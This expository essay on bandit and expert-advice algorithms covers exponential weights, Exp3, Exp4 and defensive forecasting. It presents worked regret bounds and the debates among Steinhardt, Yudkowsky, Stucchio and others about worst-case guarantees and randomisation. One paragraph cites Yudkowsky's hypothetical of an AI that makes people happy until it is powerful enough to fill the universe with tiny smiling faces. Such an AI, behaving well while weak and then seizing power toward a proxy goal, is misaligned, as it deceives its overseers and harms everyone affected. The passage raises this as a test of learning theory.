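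Each Bayesian learner in the comparison had a prior that put all its probability on one corner of the range, so some of them always played arm 1. Always playing arm 1 can earn up to 0.5 less per round than playing arm 2, while always playing arm 2 can earn at most 0.3 less than playing arm 1. The difference comes from the priors, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, since a learner with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2.

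Neither learner uses its observations here. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its reward when the learner switches. Exp3 protects against such an adversary while still using its observations. Over 1,000 rounds, it earns at least 347 under any choice of means, compared with 400 for always playing arm 2. If arm 1 consistently gives 0.7 and arm 2 gives 0.4, Exp3 earns at least 647.

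In a second experiment, the learner does have to learn which arm is which. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the arm that looks better occasionally loses 1,000, and in a safe world it never does. The infra-Bayesian learner doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian learners start with a fixed one. The table gives results for learners that always choose the action with the highest estimated value.

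| Risky worlds | Learner | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian learner does as well as a Bayesian learner with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Aryal and colleagues do not report results for the opposite mistake, a Bayesian learner that expects traps in a mostly safe world, so the table does not show whether a pessimistic prior would have worked just as well.

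In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian learner's median regret is 39.6, about 100 times that of the Bayesian learner. Each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret in these worlds, so a regret of 39.6 means the learner pulled that arm in 99 of the 100 rounds. Aryal and colleagues concede that their learner's regret still grows linearly with T. However, the same run has no regret relative to the guaranteed value, because the worse arm guarantees 0.3 per round, or 30 over 100 rounds, and the learner earns about 30.4.

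## The dispute over what a worst-case guarantee proves

Adversarial bounds hold for any sequence of bounded rewards. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* (2014), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt used results of this kind to argue against the view that Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, is the ideal behind every good method. Defenders of that view often say that frequentist methods work only if their model is correct or the data are independent draws from one distribution. Steinhardt replied that a learner can manage without either assumption.

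### A billion advisers at the races

In Steinhardt's example, a gambler who knows nothing about horses watches other people bet before each race, then places a bet. After a fairly small number of races, the gambler will have done almost as well as the best of those people, even if there are a billion of them and their results depend on one another in complicated ways.

The gambler can treat the other people as N advisers and use exponential weights with full information, scaling the result of every bet to lie between 0 and 1. Before each race, the gambler gives each adviser the weight exp(η · total result so far), draws one with probability proportional to weight, and copies that adviser's bet. After the race, the gambler knows which horse won and can work out every adviser's result. The full-information bound for K arms therefore applies with N in place of K, so the expected regret against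 the best adviser is at most √((T ln N)/2).

With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, the best η is about 0.129 and the bound is about 322, or 0.032 per race. In *How to Use Expert Advice* (1997), Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues studied the same kind of problem for yes-or-no predictions. They assumed nothing about how the outcomes arise and averaged only over the learner's random choices.

The number of advisers has little effect on the bound because an adviser's weight grows exponentially with its reward. Each adviser starts with a billionth of the total weight, and every extra unit of reward raises its weight by about 14%. An adviser 161 units ahead of all the others therefore weighs as much as the rest combined. The bound would be 107 with ten advisers, so having a hundred million times as many only triples it.

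But the best adviser may know nothing. Suppose each race has two horses and all billion advisers pick by tossing a coin. The luckiest will pick about 5,300 winners in 10,000 races, which guarantees the gambler about 4,980, slightly fewer than the 5,000 expected from tossing a coin. Steinhardt acknowledges this limit: "We aren't required to do well in an absolute sense".

### Seeing only the result of one's own choice

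The guarantee is much weaker when the learner sees only the result of the option it chose than when it sees the results of all of them. A doctor who picks one of several treatments never learns how the patient would have done on another, whereas everyone at a racecourse learns which horse won.

If the learner treats each adviser as an arm and sees only the result of the one it follows, it faces a bandit with a billion arms. Exp3's bound is then about 20 million, although the learner cannot lose more than 10,000 in 10,000 rounds. No other algorithm would help, as an example shows. Suppose one adviser, chosen at random, earns 1 in every round and the others earn nothing. The learner can try at most 10,000 advisers, so its chance of finding the good one is at most 1 in 100,000.

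The learner can do much better if it sees every adviser's recommendation and the advisers choose among only a few actions. Auer and colleagues designed Exp4 for this problem. It works as follows in each round.

1. It adds up the weights of the advisers who recommend each of the K actions, and uses these totals as the actions' probabilities.
2. It draws an action and observes its loss.
3. It divides that loss by the action's probability and charges the result to every adviser who recommended the action. The other advisers are charged nothing.

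A single observation updates a whole group of advisers. As with Exp3, the noise term in the regret bound depends on the number of arms, K. The number of advisers, N, affects the bound only through the starting weights. The regret over T rounds is therefore at most √(2TK ln N).

| What the learner observes | Algorithm | Regret bound, a billion advisers and 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Every adviser's result | Exponential weights | 322 |
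| All recommendations, and the result of one of ten actions | Exp4 | 2,036 |
| The result of one adviser | Exp3 | 20 million (useless) |

If exactly one of the ten treatments works for each patient, choosing at random succeeds 1,000 times on average. Exp4 is guaranteed to beat that only if some adviser is right more than 3,036 times. Under full information, the corresponding threshold is 1,322. So Steinhardt's claim that having a huge number of advisers weakens the guarantee only slightly still holds for bandits, provided the advisers share a short list of actions.

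### Where the assumptions went

One commenter on the essay asked what happens if the learner assumes nothing. It would have to count every possible sequence of bets as an adviser. With ten horses in each of 10,000 races, there are 10^10,000 such sequences, and the regret bound is about 10,730, more than the number of races. A shorter list makes the bound useful, but choosing it means assuming something about which strategies might work. The commenter compared this to choosing a prior, only cruder, because each strategy is either on the list or off it.

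Steinhardt agreed that learners generally need structural assumptions to make progress. He was impressed that the bound holds for correlated and even adversarial data, and does not require the true explanation to be among the candidates.

The advisers can also start with unequal weights, which makes the list less crude than the commenter suggested. For an adviser that starts with a share w of the total weight, ln(1/w) replaces ln N in the bound. Steinhardt uses a similar idea to let a learner compete with all computer programs at once, with a weaker guarantee for longer programs. For a program with a starting share of 2^(−100), the bound over 10,000 rounds is about 589 if η is tuned for that program. The bound holds even if these shares, which resemble a prior, don't represent anyone's beliefs.

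The statistician Andrew Gelman has objected to talk of guarantees more generally. He argues that a guarantee comes from an assumption, so people who boast of a guarantee are admitting to an assumption. Some readers replied with counterexamples, such as a grouping algorithm that comes within a fixed factor of the best possible answer on any data. Gelman accepted that algorithms can have such guarantees, but said the ones he sees in statistics and machine learning typically concern the accuracy of estimates or predictions and depend on a model.

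Regret bounds fit this distinction well. The gambler's bound requires that results lie within a known range and do not depend on random draws the gambler has yet to make, but it requires no model of the races. A claim about accuracy also requires an assumption about the advisers. If at least one of them will pick at least 4,000 winners, the gambler will pick at least 3,678 on average. Steinhardt likewise assumes that some model in the class has a small error and concludes that the learner's error will be only slightly larger. He argues that the Bayesian counterpart is to assume that the prior generated the data, which is rarely true.

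### Does every good method have a Bayesian explanation?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, replied in the comments on the essay that Bayesianism is a background theory of knowledge rather than a set of algorithms. In his view, "when a frequentist algorithm works, there's supposed to be a Bayesian explanation".

In one important case, Bayesian updating has a worst-case guarantee that does not require the prior to be true. Suppose the advisers give probabilities for each outcome, and an adviser's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With η = 1, exponential weights multiply each adviser's weight by that probability, which is exactly Bayes' rule. The probability that the combined forecast gives to the whole sequence is the average of the advisers' probabilities, so it is at least 1/N of the best adviser's. Taking logarithms shows that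 the regret is at most ln N, or about 21 for a billion advisers, however long the game lasts. Steinhardt also notes that exponential weights and Bayesian updating coincide for this loss.

The match is less clear for the horse bets. Steinhardt concedes that there might be a Bayesian reading of the weights, but points out that a Bayesian would always follow the adviser with the highest expected result instead of drawing one at random. Minimax duality explains the worst-case regret in terms of a prior, but the best policy for that prior may fail on other tables.

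Steinhardt and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the complete class theorem, which says roughly that for any method, some Bayesian method does at least as well in every possible world. Steinhardt objected that the theorem does not specify which prior to use, and many priors lead to terrible decisions, whereas minimax reasoning gives a particular rule. Yudkowsky answered that a theory of knowledge fails only if it gives wrong answers even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. A regret bound cannot settle this disagreement, because it is most useful to a learner who lacks the prior knowledge that Yudkowsky's test assumes.

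Yudkowsky also asked how such a guarantee would handle an AI that produces smiles by making people happy until it is powerful enough to fill the universe with tiny smiling faces instead. Steinhardt thought this was a bad test, but he sketched a learner that could also choose to consult its programmers, for a small fixed penalty. He added that without any assumptions, moving a speck of dust might blow up the universe, and that a Bayesian deals with this possibility only by giving it a low prior probability. Yudkowsky's worry is justified for ordinary regret, which can stay small even if one action ruins every later round, because the advisers the learner is compared with do badly in those rounds too.

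### A hostile world and an indifferent one

The blogger Chris Stucchio objected that the adversarial bandit belongs to game theory, not statistics, because it has no distribution to estimate. He added that if every non-Bayesian method counts as frequentist, then so does solving the wave equation. Steinhardt had said at the start that he was using "frequentist" loosely. The label doesn't affect the theorems, but the objection does narrow what they support. A regret bound is an argument for worst-case reasoning and hardly bears on the significance tests and confidence intervals that many people associate with frequentist statistics.

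Stucchio also objects that the adversarial model treats the world as hostile rather than indifferent. In an indifferent world, people stop clicking on advertisements for Beanie Babies because the toys have gone out of fashion, not to spite the advertiser. Stucchio agrees that it is unrealistic to assume constant click rates, but recommends describing the changes with a probability distribution instead of assuming that an adversary chooses them.

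An environment that isn't working against the learner still produces some table of rewards, so the adversarial guarantee covers it. A deterministic algorithm can still fail there, as UCB did when it earned nothing from rewards that simply alternated. But when fashions change, the best arm changes too, so low regret against a single arm may mean little. A learner with a good model of the changes could do far better than the guarantee.

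### Why can't the adversary predict the coin?

Yudkowsky had raised a separate objection, to randomisation itself, in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008). The algorithm in the title, by Littlestone and Warmuth, predicts yes or no, whichever has more weight behind it, then halves the weight of every adviser who was wrong. If the best of N advisers makes m mistakes, the algorithm makes at most 2.41(m + log₂ N) mistakes. A randomised version picks each side with probability proportional to its weight, and its expected number of mistakes is at most 1.39m + 2 ln N. For a billion advisers and m = 2,000, the bounds are about 4,900 and 2,800 mistakes.

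When the deterministic version makes a mistake, at least half the weight was on the wrong side, so the total weight falls by at least a quarter. In the worst case, only slightly more than half the weight is on the wrong side each time. The randomised version would then be wrong only about half the time, while the total weight would fall by the same amount.

Yudkowsky found the improvement suspicious, since random numbers contain no information about the outcomes. The learner receives the same feedback whatever it predicts, so randomising cannot help it explore. He then imagined a quantum device that gives the learner and the adversary copies of the same random string. The learner's predictions are as random as before, but the better bound no longer holds. That bound assumes an adversary who can read the learner's code but not its random numbers, a restriction Yudkowsky considered arbitrary.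 Stucchio had the same doubt about an opponent who can predict a program's strategy but not its random-number generator.

Steinhardt replied that the restriction describes many real situations well. A learner can hide its source of randomness, and if secure pseudo-random generators exist, no adversary can predict the output. He would gladly assume that the rest of the learner's behaviour was hidden too, if there were an equally reliable way to hide it. He later added that the opponent need not be a superintelligence, because anyone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors can stop losing by choosing at random. Randomisation also helps when there is no opponent, as in randomised trials, where it protects researchers from differences between patients that nobody has thought to measure.

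Against an oblivious adversary, when the learner's random choices are made matters more than whether they are secret. The learner's rule exists before the rewards are set, so the adversary can choose rewards that exploit it, or the rewards can suit it badly by accident. A coin the learner tosses after the reward table is complete cannot affect the table. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the random string exists before the adversary chooses, so it is in effect part of the rule.

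Mathematical results settle much of this dispute. For any known distribution over reward tables, some deterministic policy does at least as well as every randomised one, as Steinhardt accepts. But when each policy is judged on its worst table, some randomised policy does better than every deterministic one. Yudkowsky is right that a smaller upper bound does not prove an algorithm better, but here there is also a lower bound on the regret of deterministic learners. With two advisers who always disagree, an adversary can force a regret of at least 5,000 on any deterministic learner in 10,000 rounds, compared with at most 59 for randomised exponential weights. The same lower bound holds for deterministic learners in a two-armed bandit. Yudkowsky's point about exploration applies only to full information. In a bandit, the learner's choice determines what it sees, and Exp3 relies on random choices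 to estimate losses.

The remaining question is which environments to design for. Yudkowsky predicts that the deterministic version will do better on real problems, where outcomes rarely depend on predictions of the algorithm's choices, as long as some advisers beat chance. Simple examples support both sides. If 101 independent advisers are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right about 98% of the time in the first round, while a randomly chosen adviser is right only 60% of the time. But a commenter on Steinhardt's essay described two horses that win alternately, with one adviser always backing the first horse and another always backing the second. Following the adviser with more wins, and tossing a coin when they are level, picks the winner in 25% of races, while the randomised version picks it in about 42%.

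Another commenter there said that learners should care about the expected result, not about an adversarial universe. Someone replied, "Expectation with respect to what distribution?"

### Forecasts that only correct past mistakes

Perdomo and Recht's *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) uses worst-case guarantees but claims much less for them. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced defensive forecasting in 2005. The forecaster first decides how to score its forecasts, then chooses each forecast to offset the errors made so far.

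Suppose the outcomes are 0 or 1 and the score is the difference between the average forecast and the average outcome. In this case, the method forecasts 0 first and then repeats the previous outcome each round, which keeps the difference to at most 1/T after T rounds. If the outcomes are 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., every forecast is wrong, yet the score is perfect after any even number of rounds.

In an even stranger example from Perdomo and Recht, a forecaster has to name a level each round so that the outcome stays at or below it in 90% of rounds. The forecaster can achieve this without looking at any data by naming the highest possible value in nine rounds out of ten and the lowest in the other.

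Regret is harder to game than these scores, but Perdomo and Recht stress that low-regret predictions are only as good as the baseline, and nobody can guarantee in advance that the baseline will fit. They also separate the algorithm from the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which the proof of a regret bound does not use.

That assumption matters again for race 10,001. If the races are independent draws from one distribution, the gambler can pick one of the first 10,000 races at random and reuse the weights from just before it. Perdomo and Recht explain why the expected result in the next race is then within 0.032 of the best adviser's. Without some such assumption, the bound of 322 covers only the first 10,000 races, and the adviser who did best in them may lose every race from then on.
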